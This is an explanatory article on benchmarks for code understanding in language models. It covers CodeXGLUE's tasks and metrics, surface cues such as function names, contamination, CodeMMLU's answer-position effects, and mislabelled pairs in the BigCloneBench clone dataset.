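# Benchmarks for code understanding in large language models: HumanEval, CodeXGLUE and their successors

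## What it means for a model to understand code, and how a test can check it

A code-understanding benchmark is a fixed set of tasks about computer programs and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the tasks to a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. They infer from the score whether the model understands what the programs do, although a high score alone does not prove that it does. Such models learn from public source code as well as prose. They can complete a half-written function, describe an unfamiliar one in English or find the fault in a failing program. With access to files and a terminal, they can also work as coding agents, carrying out such tasks over many steps. Models do all these tasks better if they can work out what a piece of code will do.

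### A program's text and its semantics

Program semantics is what a program does when it runs, as opposed to how its text looks. In well-written code the two agree so closely that a reader hardly notices the difference. They come apart in this Python function:

```python
def sum_list(numbers):
    result = 1
    for n in numbers:
        result = result * n
    return result
```

The name suggests addition, but the loop multiplies. Given the list [2, 3, 4], the correct answer is 24, but a reader who relies on the name would answer 9. The name is a surface cue, which is a feature of the text, such as a variable name or a familiar phrase, that suggests an answer even to a reader who hasn't worked out what the code does.

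The program trace is a precise way to describe what the second reader knows. It is the sequence of states that a program passes through on a given input, and Jin and Rinard (2024) use it in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. For [2, 3, 4], the variable `result` takes the values 1, 2, 6 and 24. The meaning of the program is the collection of all its traces. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, use the term functionality for a coarser notion, which keeps only the mapping from inputs to outputs. If the loop ran through the list backwards, `result` would take the values 1, 4, 12 and 24, so the trace would differ but the output would be the same. A question about the final output can therefore test something different from a question about a variable halfway through.

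Neither notion depends on the name `sum_list`. Renaming the function to `f` everywhere is a meaning-preserving rewrite, a change to a program's text that leaves its behaviour the same.

Names are still useful evidence, because programmers mostly name functions for what they do. Shen and colleagues point out that human readers use names too, and that misleading cues in code can give programmers a false first impression. To test which evidence models follow when name and code conflict, they replaced the names in each function with names from an unrelated one, then had models choose between descriptions of the two functions. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 92.84% to 52.39%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 98.98% to 76.11%. Neutral placeholders such as `var0` didn't change GPT-4o-mini's score, so its errors came from the false names rather than the loss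 of the true ones. Both models are old by the standards of 2026, so the results show that models can rely on names over code, but not how common this is in current models.

### The parts of a benchmark

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. For code, it helps to divide the benchmark further into the items, the reference answers, the scoring rule and the resources the model may use. Any of these can let a model score well without understanding the code.

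Suppose a function named `sum_list` actually multiplies the numbers in a list, and a test item requires a model to state what it returns for [1, 2, 3]. The sum and the product are both 6, so a model that relies only on the name answers correctly, and the item doesn't test whether the model understands the code. Items that have circulated on the public internet have a different problem, contamination, which means that benchmark problems or their answers are in a model's training data. A model may then recall an answer that it was supposed to derive. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, looked for this by changing the inputs of known programs so that the correct outputs also changed. On contest programs from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick still gave the old output in nine cases. When they also replaced the names with misleading ones, the number dropped to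 three, which suggests that familiar names had helped trigger the recall.

The reference answer is the answer that a benchmark treats as correct. It can come from people, from a rule or from running the code. For example, running `sum_list` on [2, 3, 4] returns 24, which is the product of the numbers, not their sum. But many tests of code description use the programmer's own documentation as the reference. If the comment above the function reads "returns the sum of a list", a model gets credit for repeating the function's name and loses it for correctly describing the loop. Such errors can survive for years because few people check for them. In *How Should We Build A Benchmark?*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 code benchmarks from the decade to 2024 and found that about 70% had no quality check on their data, while nearly 80% did nothing about contamination or did not mention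 it.

A strict scoring rule can still reveal little about whether a model understands code. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% use exact matching, which accepts only the reference answer. But if a function returns only True or False and the answers are balanced, a guesser is right half the time. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations? (2025)* describes a correct answer with a wrong explanation. A function joins the first letters of a list of words and compares the result with a given string. For the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", it returns False because the joined letters are "aa". The model CodeGemma answered False, but explained that the function compares the first letter of each word with the first letter of the string, which would have made the answer True.

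Looser rules can give credit to wrong answers. Some benchmarks score a description by the words it shares with the reference. The wrong description "adds all numbers in the list and returns the result" shares nine of its ten words with the correct one, which begins with "multiplies". For code that a model writes, the usual standard is functional correctness, or whether the code behaves as required. In practice, this means whether it passes a set of tests. If the tests for a product function use only [1, 2, 3] and [2, 2], a function that adds the numbers will also pass. Cao and colleagues found that test coverage, or how much of the code the tests run, had been considered in only 8.7% of the benchmarks they examined.

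The meaning of a score also depends on which tools the model may use. With a Python interpreter, a model can run `sum_list` and report 24 without following the code, so its score reflects the model and its tools together. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) therefore disabled tools, retrieval and code execution when models predicted the behaviour of programs. It varied the reasoning mode instead. With reasoning on, a model writes out intermediate steps before answering; with it off, the model answers immediately or nearly so. GPT-5.6 Sol got 74.8% of its answers right with reasoning set high and 25.2% with it off or at the provider's minimum. Prompts can serve a similar purpose. *CodeCrash* (2025) has one prompt that demands only the answer and another that tells the model to execute the program step by step. Writing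 down 1, 2, 6, 24 is a way of following the code, so success with reasoning on is valid, but a score is hard to interpret unless the reasoning setting is reported with it.

### A working definition

Psychologists long ago faced the same difficulty with traits such as personality, which no instrument measures directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations (2026)* applies two of their classic checks to language models. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and the pattern of scores should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). If two tests of code understanding ranked models in unrelated orders, at least one of them would be measuring something else. Of the benchmark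 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

For testing purposes, a model can be said to understand a program to the extent that it answers questions about the program's behaviour correctly, and its answers remain correct when the wording, input or implementation changes. This definition follows Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), who start in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* from the premise that developers maintaining a program must be able to predict its behaviour however it is coded and whichever inputs it receives.

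For `sum_list`, a model that understands the function should answer 24 for [2, 3, 4], whether the question is worded as "the return value" or "the result of the call". It should answer 0 for [5, 0, 2] and 1 for the empty list. It should still answer 24 after someone renames the function or replaces the loop with recursion. A model that always answered 24 would pass most of these checks, so the answer also has to change when an edit alters the behaviour, for example by starting from 0 and adding. Understanding is therefore a matter of degree and specific to a program, since a model may follow short loops reliably and make mistakes in long ones.

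The definition covers what code does and leaves out what its author intended. Le and colleagues describe these as two channels, with structure fixing the behaviour and names conveying the intent. A programmer who found `sum_list` in a real project would probably conclude that it contains a bug, and would need both channels to do so. Tasks such as summarising or repairing code draw on intent, so removing the names can lower a model's score even if it follows the code. Stating a return value depends only on behaviour, so the loss of intent cannot explain a lower score on that task.

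### Evidence from inside the model

This definition is behavioural, since it rests only on the model's answers. Some researchers also want evidence about internal processing, because a model can reach a correct output in different ways. Chen and colleagues note that it may simulate each update, derive a formula or recognise a familiar algorithm, and that accuracy cannot distinguish between these methods.

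The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of a program from the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents (2026)* cites an early study by Troshin and Chirkova, from 2022, in which code models encoded syntax and names well but captured little about deeper properties, such as whether two programs compute the same thing.

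Jin and Rinard used a deliberately simple setting, training a model on 500,000 random programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program was preceded by five pairs of starting and finishing grids, but the training text never included the grids in between. Even so, as the model wrote new programs, probes could recover from its hidden states approximately where the robot was, which way it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The probes became more accurate later in training, as the share of the model's programs that were correct rose to 92.4%.

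Jin and Rinard tested whether the hidden states merely stored the program's text and the probe had learned to interpret it. They trained new probes on an alternative semantics, in which the same commands had different effects. If the states held only text, these probes should have done about as well as the original ones, but they did worse. This is a good argument that the states held more than text, but the programs had no loops or conditions, so it supports only limited conclusions about ordinary code.

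A probe may be able to read information that the model cannot yet use. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by copying a hidden state into a second run with the code removed and letting the model's remaining layers finish the computation. Where both points could be located in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model's own later layers could decode it.

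Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, which probed language models for the roles that variables play. They class `result` in `sum_list` as a "gatherer", a variable that accumulates the effect of individual values. It would also be a gatherer in a true summing function, so even a perfect probe for that role would not separate the two readers of the example. Given an original program and an edited one in which the variable no longer had its role, the study's probes ranked the original higher in 81% to 88% of pairs. But when their output was a simple yes or no, they still wrongly found the role in about 70% of the edited programs.

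Evidence from inside a model can strengthen or weaken a conclusion drawn from its answers, but does not yet replace that conclusion. Probing also requires access to hidden states, which users of a commercial interface do not have, while benchmarks use the model's answers.

### The range of existing tests

Code benchmarks are numerous but unevenly spread across tasks and languages. *Surveying the Benchmarking Landscape of Large Language Models in Code Intelligence* (Abdollahi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 142 papers published between January 2020 and June 2025 and counted 156 benchmarks covering 32 tasks. Of these, 86 were for code generation, which tests writing code rather than reading it. Python appeared in 77% of the datasets. Wider searches have found more benchmarks. Cao and colleagues covered 274, including 99 for code generation, and *Position: Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize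 Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* covers 572 from 2014 to 2025.

The main kinds of test give the model different tasks. CodeXGLUE, a collection from 2021, compares a model's output with stored answers. HumanEval, from the same year, has the model write short functions and runs tests on them. In CRUXEval (2024), the model receives a finished function and must state what it returns on a given input (output prediction) or find an input that produces a given output (input prediction). Other tests have the model state the values of a program's variables at a chosen point during a run, known as an intermediate state. Tests of relations have the model judge whether two programs are equivalent, whether one statement depends on another, or which function calls which. Repository benchmarks give the model a whole software project, with a fault to repair or a question to answer. Researchers can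 repeat most of these tests after rewriting the program without changing its meaning. They can also keep the program the same and change the rules of the language, as *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) does.

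## CodeXGLUE: ten tasks scored against stored answers

By 2020 researchers had datasets for many problems in code, such as finding duplicated functions or suggesting the next line, but no suite that covered a wide range of them. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, February 2021) combined 14 datasets into ten tasks. Its name, which stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark for code, refers to GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks that researchers used to compare language models. Microsoft's *CodeXGLUE* announcement cites GLUE and the image collection ImageNet as evidence that a varied benchmark can help a field grow.

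In the conference version of the paper, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2021) explain their choice of tasks through an imaginary developer. He starts from an open-source project with no documentation, so he needs summaries of its functions. Later he searches for a sorting function, translates it into another language, looks for bugs and removes duplicated code. The cloze test, in which a model fills in a hidden word, is the only task that isn't part of his work. Lu and colleagues included it to check directly whether models understand code semantics.

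| Task | Input | Output | Dataset | Metric | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | Two functions, or one program | Same behaviour or not, or a ranking of similar programs | BigCloneBench, POJ-104 | F1, mean average precision | Understanding |
| Defect detection | A C function | Vulnerable or not | Devign | Accuracy | Understanding |
| Cloze test | A function with one word hidden | The hidden word | CT-all, CT-max/min | Accuracy | Understanding |
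| Code search | An English query, alone or with a function | A ranking of functions, or match or no match | AdvTest, WebQueryTest | Mean reciprocal rank, F1 | Understanding |
| Code summarisation | A function | An English description | CodeSearchNet | BLEU | Both |
| Code completion | Unfinished code | The next token or line | PY150, Github Java Corpus | Accuracy, exact match, edit similarity | Generation |
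| Code repair | A faulty Java function | The corrected function | Bugs2Fix | Exact match, BLEU, CodeBLEU | Generation |
| Code translation | A Java or C# function | The same function in the other language | CodeTrans | Exact match, BLEU, CodeBLEU | Generation |
| Text-to-code generation | A description and the surrounding class | A Java method | CONCODE | Exact match, BLEU, CodeBLEU | Generation |
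| Documentation translation | Documentation in one human language | The same text in another | Microsoft Docs | BLEU | Generation |

For each of these metrics, a program compares the model's output with a reference answer, which may be a label, a word, a function or a sentence. The program does not run any code that the model writes.

The suite came with three baseline systems. CodeBERT handles the tasks in which a model labels or ranks code. Its developers started with RoBERTa, a model of ordinary English text, and trained it further on 2.4 million functions in six programming languages. CodeGPT writes code from left to right and handles completion and text-to-code generation. The third system, an encoder-decoder, handles repair, translation and summarisation, using one network to read the input and another to write the output. CodeBERT and CodeGPT have about 125 million parameters each,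 which is very small by 2026 standards.

### Clone and defect detection

A clone is code that duplicates other code, either in its wording or in what it does. In the BigCloneBench task, a model receives two Java methods and predicts whether they do the same thing. Lu and colleagues drew the pairs from 9,134 methods, with 901,028 pairs for training and 415,416 for testing. Non-clone pairs greatly outnumber clones, so they scored the task by F1 instead of accuracy.

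F1 combines precision, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true clones that it finds. Suppose that 10 of 100 pairs are clones, and a model answers "yes" for 8 pairs, 6 of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and its recall is 6/10 = 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.6}{0.75 + 0.6} \approx 0.67$$

A model that always answered "no" would be right for 90% of the pairs, but its F1 would be 0.

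CodeBERT's F1 was 96.5 in the February version of the paper, higher than the 95.0 of the best earlier system, which analysed the structure of the code explicitly. In the conference version, CodeBERT's score is 94.1, slightly below that system's. RoBERTa, which was not trained on any code before this task, reached 91.3, so most of what the task requires can be learned from its own labelled pairs.

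The POJ-104 task uses student solutions to 104 programming exercises, with 500 C or C++ programs for each. Given one program, a model ranks the others and should place the 499 that solve the same exercise first. The metric is mean average precision. If a query has two correct matches and the model ranks them first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. The final score is the mean over all queries. The 24 exercises in the test set don't appear in the training set, so a model can't succeed by learning to recognise particular exercises. CodeBERT scored 82.67 and RoBERTa 76.67. But solutions to the same exercise often have to print the same words, and a model can use cues like these to match programs without working out what they do.

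For defect detection, a model reads one C function and decides whether it has a weakness an attacker could exploit. The Devign dataset contains 27,318 functions from two open-source projects, the emulator QEMU and the video software FFmpeg. Its makers collected security-related changes to the code and labelled the functions by hand. CodeBERT's accuracy was 62.08%, while a much simpler network Lu and colleagues trained from scratch reached 59.37%. Either the pretrained models had learned little that helps find vulnerabilities, or the dataset does not measure what they learned. Later researchers found many wrong labels in both Devign and BigCloneBench, which makes scores on either hard to interpret.

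### The cloze test

In a cloze test, a model restores a word removed from a text. The larger of the two code versions, CT-all, has 176,115 items and 930 possible answers. The smaller, CT-max/min, has 2,615 items, and the answer is always "max" or "min". Its items come from *CodeBERT* (2020), the paper that introduced the model of that name. *CodeBERT* used them to examine what a model had learned in its general training, so the model gets no further training before the test.

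Choosing between "max" and "min" looks like a good test of semantics, because the words occur in similar places but have opposite effects. CodeBERT chose correctly in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the programming language, and RoBERTa in 59% to 74%. Guessing would give 50%. Some languages have very few test items. Ruby has 38, so CodeBERT's 13-point lead there amounts to five answers.

Many items probably don't require a model to work out what the code does. Lu and colleagues print this example, from a Python method whose documentation mentions finding the smallest and largest values of every feature:

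```python
self._x_min = X.____(axis=0)
self._x_max = X.max(axis=0)
```

The variable on the left of the first line is called `_x_min`, which reveals the answer. The second line repeats the pattern with "max" in both places. If the variables were called `a` and `b`, a model would have to infer the operation from how later code uses them. CodeBERT's score shows that it had learned how programmers pair names with operations better than RoBERTa had, but it doesn't show that it could work out which operation a program needs.

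### Code search, with and without names

One of the two code search tasks, WebQueryTest, uses real queries from a commercial search engine. A model is given a query and a Python function and predicts whether the function answers the query. Thirteen developers labelled 1,046 such pairs and judged 422 of them to be matches. A system that always answered "yes" would have perfect recall and a precision of 422/1,046, for an F1 of 57.5. RoBERTa's F1 was no better, at 57.49, and CodeBERT's was 58.95, only about 1.5 points higher.

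The other search task is a ranking problem. It draws on CodeSearchNet, a collection of public functions and their documentation. The first paragraph of a function's documentation serves as the query, and a model should rank that function above all other candidates. The metric is mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

Here |Q| is the number of queries and rank_i is the position of the correct function for query i. If the correct functions for three queries come first, second and fourth, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58.

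On the Python part of CodeSearchNet, CodeBERT had an MRR of 0.869 and RoBERTa 0.809. Lu and colleagues then replaced function and variable names with neutral ones, which doesn't change what the code does. CodeBERT's MRR fell to 0.507 and RoBERTa's to 0.419. In one of their examples, the query is "Scans through a string for substrings matched some patterns." The matching function was originally `matchall(text, patterns)`, which shares words with the query, and became `func(arg0, arg1)`.

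Because of this result, CodeXGLUE introduced a harder test set, AdvTest, in which all function and variable names are neutral. For each query, AdvTest ranks all 19,210 functions in its test set, while earlier tests ranked 1,000. CodeBERT's MRR on AdvTest was 0.272 and RoBERTa's was 0.183. These scores are lower partly because there are more candidates, so only the earlier comparison isolates the effect of names.

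The fall from 0.869 to 0.507 is good evidence that CodeBERT's high search score depended on names, but weaker evidence that the model ignored what the code does, because queries often describe intent, which names convey. Without its name, a function called `vat` that returns a price multiplied by 0.2 could be calculating a tax or a discount. The models had also learned from code with ordinary names, so some of the loss may come from unfamiliar names such as `arg0` and `arg1`. The score of 0.507 is still far above the roughly 0.007 that a random ordering of 1,000 candidates would give, although the renamed code kept some helpful words in calls to library functions such as `re.findall`.

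Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARC*, repeated the experiment on newer search models, using 1,245 C and C++ functions from public projects. They had language models write the queries and told them not to use names from the code. With neutral names, the MRR of Voyage-code-3, a commercial model, fell only slightly, from 0.869 to 0.842, for functions that use only standard types and library functions. It fell from 0.921 to 0.772 for functions that use types defined elsewhere in the project, and from 0.854 to 0.586 for functions that call other functions from the project, when the model was also given their code.

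Wang and colleagues conclude that search models rely on wording instead of semantics. Their results for simple functions don't fit that conclusion well, since the model still found nearly all of them from the body of the code. The loss on functions that call others is stronger evidence of a weakness. The model had access to the code of the called functions, so if it could follow the calls, it would have needed the names much less. But these snippets were also much longer, averaging about 70 lines compared with 13 for the simple functions.

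*ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) tests search models by changing what code does while keeping its names. It contains queries for 939 Python tasks, each with a working function and up to four faulty copies. Each copy differs from the original by one small edit, such as a wrong comparison, and fails at least one test. The paper evaluates embedding models, which turn the query and each function into lists of numbers and rank the functions by how close their numbers are to the query's. The best model always had a working function among its top ten results, but ranked one first for only 33.1% of queries. Picking at random from the right group of five functions would put a working one first about 20% of the time.

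When the leading models' first choice was wrong, it was almost always a faulty copy of the right function. The models could tell what a function was about, but often not whether it worked. Kapoor and Khan point out that search tests such as those in CodeXGLUE cannot reveal this problem, because their candidates don't include near-identical faulty versions. On these tests, a model that recognised topics perfectly but couldn't recognise correct behaviour would get the same score as one that recognised both.

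### Summarisation and word overlap

In code summarisation, a model reads a function and writes a short English description of it. The reference answer is the first paragraph of the programmer's documentation. The metric is BLEU, which comes from machine translation and measures how many of the words and short phrases in the model's output also occur in the reference.

Suppose the reference is "return the largest value in the list" and a model writes "return the smallest value in the list". Six of the model's seven words occur in the reference, as do four of its six two-word phrases, two of its five three-word phrases and one of its four four-word phrases. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions:

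$$\left(\frac{6}{7} \times \frac{4}{6} \times \frac{2}{5} \times \frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.49$$

It also lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference, which doesn't apply here. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, this wrong description scores 49. The correct description "finds the maximum element of an array" scores 0 because it shares only the word "the" with the reference. Lu and colleagues used a smoothed version of BLEU, which avoids zeros for short texts but still measures shared words rather than shared meaning.

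The best baseline, built on CodeBERT, had an average BLEU of 17.83 across six programming languages, and the same system built on RoBERTa had 16.57. It is hard to tell from these scores whether the CodeBERT system described more functions correctly or learned more of the phrases that programmers use in documentation.

The code repair results show the same problem more clearly. Lu and colleagues scored a baseline that returns the faulty function unchanged. On short functions, it got a BLEU of 78.06 without fixing anything, because a bug is usually a small part of a function. CodeBERT produced exactly the stored correction in 16.4% of cases, yet its BLEU was slightly lower, at 77.42. The suite also reports CodeBLEU, which adds comparisons of the code's structure and of how values pass between variables. CodeBLEU still compares the output with one stored answer, and later research found that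 such overlap scores are a poor guide to whether code works.

### Why the suite suited models trained for each task

CodeXGLUE dates from a period when researchers fine-tuned a small pretrained model separately for each task, by training it further on examples of that task. Lu and colleagues report training times of 1 to 30 hours per dataset on two graphics processors, so a university group could take part. The suite provides training data for every task except the cloze test, and some of the datasets are very large.

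Fine-tuning teaches a model a dataset's conventions as well as the skill the dataset is meant to test. A model fine-tuned on 250,000 Python functions with their documentation learns how long the first paragraph usually is and how it begins. A general chat model without this training may describe a function more accurately and in more detail, and get a lower BLEU score as a result. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on Devign learns which kinds of function the dataset's makers tended to label as vulnerable.

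The ranking tasks also suit chat models poorly. To compare every AdvTest query directly with every candidate function, a chat model would have to process about 369 million pairs, while an embedding model processes each query and each function only once. For this reason, researchers still use CodeSearchNet for search models, including those in *XSearch* (2026), while developers of chat models rarely report results on CodeXGLUE as a whole.

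Contamination is another obstacle. The functions and comments come largely from public repositories, and a summarisation answer is the comment that stood above the function, so a model trained on a large part of GitHub may have seen both. This is possible even though Microsoft keeps the official test answers private and participants send in their predictions by email.

### CodeMMLU: the same breadth in multiple-choice form

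Multiple-choice questions avoid some of these difficulties. They need no fine-tuning or measure of word overlap, and any chat model can answer them. *CodeMMLU* (Nguyen Manh, Phan Chau and colleagues, 2024), named after MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, contains 19,912 such questions on 52 topics. More than half test knowledge of programming languages, databases and software design, and come from teaching websites and web archives. The rest involve actual code, and a model may have to fill a gap in a program, choose the right repair, select a correct solution or predict whether a program will run normally or fail in a particular way. Where the options are pieces of code, Nguyen Manh and colleagues had language models write plausible wrong ones and ran them to confirm they didn't work.

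Of the models tested, OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest overall score, 62.36%, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 61.65%. GPT-4o scored 56.40% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only 43.91%. All of these models are now old, and the results about multiple choice itself are more lasting. The clearest comes from an experiment that moved the correct answer between positions. For each HumanEval problem, the models had to choose the correct solution from four options.

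| Accuracy (%) when the correct answer is | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.24 | 81.10 | 85.37 | 79.27 |
| GPT-4o | 80.49 | 78.05 | 71.34 | 70.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 22.56 | 74.39 | 71.95 | 63.41 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 1.22 | 82.32 | 75.00 | 56.10 |

DeepSeek-Coder almost never chose option A, so its score reflects the position of the correct answer more than the model's understanding of the code. The stronger models' scores varied much less with answer position, but still by about 10 points, which is more than the gap between many models in the overall ranking.

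Nguyen Manh and colleagues also found that models often wrote a correct solution to a HumanEval problem but failed to select one from a list, or the reverse. They suggest that tests of writing code may overestimate understanding. That is possible, but a preference for certain answer letters would produce the same mismatch in a model such as DeepSeek-Coder.

Some scores are too low to reflect a lack of understanding alone. On the questions about how a program will run, GPT-4o-mini scored 11.97% and Claude 3 Sonnet 3.32%, whereas guessing among the four options would score about 25%. The marking program searched for a few fixed phrases, such as "answer is B", and counted any reply it couldn't parse as unanswered. The models may have replied in another form, or consistently chosen one wrong option.

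The stored answers can be doubtful too. One question asks for the term for converting a primitive value into an object of its wrapper class, and the reference answer is "autoboxing". GPT-4o chose that option when it answered immediately. When it reasoned step by step, it noted that autoboxing is the automatic form of the conversion and that the question didn't mention automation. It therefore chose "boxing" and was marked wrong, although its reasoning was sound and the question was imprecise. Nguyen Manh and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's results, which they attribute to the many questions that test knowledge and need no reasoning.

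A simple check for any multiple-choice test of code is to remove the code. *Seeing is Coding* (2026) reports this check on LongCodeQA, a set of questions about long source code. Given only the questions and answer options, GPT-5.1 still chose correctly 81.5% of the time. The study attributes this to memorised answers, although some wrong options may also have been easy to rule out.

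## Wrong labels and shortcuts in clone and vulnerability datasets

CodeXGLUE uses BigCloneBench for clone detection and Devign for defect detection, the two tasks in the benchmark that look most like tests of program semantics. Many of the labels in both datasets are wrong, and a model can score well on both by relying on surface cues.

### The four types of clone

Researchers usually sort clones into four types. Type-1 clones are identical except for spacing, layout and comments. Type-2 clones may also differ in their names and in fixed values such as numbers. In Type-3 clones, some statements differ or are missing from one copy. Type-4 clones do the same thing with different code. For example, one function may multiply the numbers in a list with a loop, and another may do it by recursion.

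Types 1 to 3 are called syntactic clones, and a tool can find them by comparing text. Finding Type-4 clones, or semantic clones, requires some grasp of what the code does. The border between Type-3 and Type-4 is vague because the usual definition of Type-3 sets no limit on how many statements may differ. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so anyone building a large dataset has to rely on human judgement, tests or some indirect rule.

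### How BigCloneBench forms its pairs

BigCloneBench covers 43 "functionalities", which are tasks common in Java projects, such as copying a file or sending an email. Each has a brief specification and at least one example method. A search of 25,000 open-source projects picked out methods containing words that suggested one of these tasks. Human judges then compared each method with the specification and examples to decide whether it had the functionality, but 88% of the methods had only one judge. The judges' instructions allowed a method to count even if it also did unrelated things.

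The judges did not check whether the accepted methods were clones of one another. Instead, a program paired all the accepted methods and examples for a functionality and recorded every pair as a true clone. For "Copy File", there were 3,084 accepted methods and six examples, which gives

$$\frac{3{,}090 \times 3{,}089}{2} = 4{,}772{,}505$$

pairs, more than half of the 8.9 million in the whole dataset.

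One of the six "Copy File" examples is a single library call that copies a file. The judges also accepted a method that uploads a file to an FTP server, since uploading makes a copy. The two methods therefore form a "true" pair, although a programmer could not use one in place of the other.

The program then sorted the true pairs by how much text they shared. Pairs with less than half of their lines or words in common went into a group called "Weakly Type-3/Type-4", which holds 95.3% of the total. Researchers have used this group as a collection of semantic clones. But two methods that do different things would also share little text, so low overlap can't show that a pair is a semantic clone.

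### How many of the pairs are clones

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, checked a random sample of 406 pairs from this group. They counted two methods as functionally similar if both achieve the same result or perform the same task, and that task is the main purpose of each. Each author judged every pair independently, and they settled their 42 disagreements by discussion. Only 27 pairs met the definition. After weighting the functionalities by size, they estimated that 93.9% of the pairs are mislabelled, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.5% to 96.2%. A detector that judged main purposes perfectly would therefore accept about 6% of these "true" pairs and be marked wrong for rejecting the rest.

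The interval covers only sampling uncertainty, not uncertainty in the judgements. Treating all 42 disputed pairs as real clones lowers the estimate to 84.4%. The two judges had criticised the dataset before, and they acknowledge that this could have biased them. As a further check, they gave the pairs to GPT-4o without the dataset's labels or their own, and it agreed with them on 394 of the 406.

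A defender of BigCloneBench could object that the result depends on a strict definition. The original judges assessed whether a method contains a functionality, not whether that is its main purpose. A tool that found the FTP upload could help a programmer who wanted to replace all the file-copying code in a project. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul accept that such a task is conceivable, but reply that the dataset's makers defined Type-4 clones as code that implements the same functionality. They also report finding no paper that uses the pairs in the looser sense.

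Many labels are also wrong under the looser reading. Both reviewers judged that 219 of the 779 different methods in the sample lacked the stated functionality altogether. One method labeled as transposing a matrix actually calculates the distances between points, and another generates a random graph.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul do not object to using BigCloneBench for its original purpose, measuring how many syntactic clones a tool finds, and they note that its makers did not intend it for semantic clone detection. They did not sample pairs that include an example method, or pairs with more text in common. Of 179 papers that used BigCloneBench, they classed 128 as making claims that the wrong labels could weaken, though those claims may still be true.

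The 93.9% estimate does not apply directly to CodeXGLUE, which uses a modified version of an earlier release, with 9,126 methods. But the same process produced its true pairs, and its non-clone pairs are doubtful for a different reason. CodeXGLUE has 1,170,339 non-clone pairs, while the original release had 258,574, and the source of the extra pairs is unclear. Another derived dataset contains non-clone pairs created on the assumption that methods with different functionalities are never clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found signs of the same practice in CodeXGLUE. The assumption is unsafe because functionalities overlap. For example, at least 77 of the methods accepted for "Copy Directory" call a method that copies a file.

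### How models scored well anyway

CodeBERT reached an F1 of about 95 on this task despite the many wrong labels, probably because it learned to recognise the functionalities. The search for "Copy File" methods looked for words such as `transferFrom`, or `read` together with `write`, so the methods it found share vocabulary. If most non-clone pairs combine two different functionalities, a model can classify many pairs correctly by checking whether both methods use the same kinds of words.

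A 2022 study by Yu and colleagues supports this explanation. According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, a simple linear model that compared only the names in the two methods did about as well as three specialised neural networks. When Yu and colleagues replaced the names with abstract ones, the networks' F1 fell by 16% to 27%, so the networks relied on names to some extent.

Another way to test the explanation is to use functionalities that a model has not seen in training. Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT*, first repeated the CodeXGLUE test and got an F1 of 94.4. On pairs of new methods, some with familiar functionalities, CodeBERT's F1 was 68.3. On pairs with new functionalities it was 49.0, because the model found only 32.7% of the labelled clones. Some of the missed pairs were probably not real clones, so this result is a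 poor measure of how well CodeBERT recognises clones, but it does show that the high score depended on familiar functionalities.

Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, ran a broader version of this test on three models trained to detect clones. They held out each of 23 functionalities in turn, and also tested transfer between BigCloneBench and a set of Java pairs from Stack Overflow, where two good answers to the same question count as clones. The first column of results comes from the models' original evaluations.

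| F1 (%) | Familiar functionalities | One functionality held out | BigCloneBench to Stack Overflow | Stack Overflow to BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 | 65.7 | 63.2 |
| ASTNN | 93.8 | 77.3 | 65.2 | 42.7 |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 49.8 |

Scores fell by 31 points on average. In the last three columns, half of the test pairs are clones, so a program that always answered "clone" would have an F1 of about 67. Only CodeBERT and ASTNN beat that score, and only when the held-out functionality came from the dataset they had trained on.

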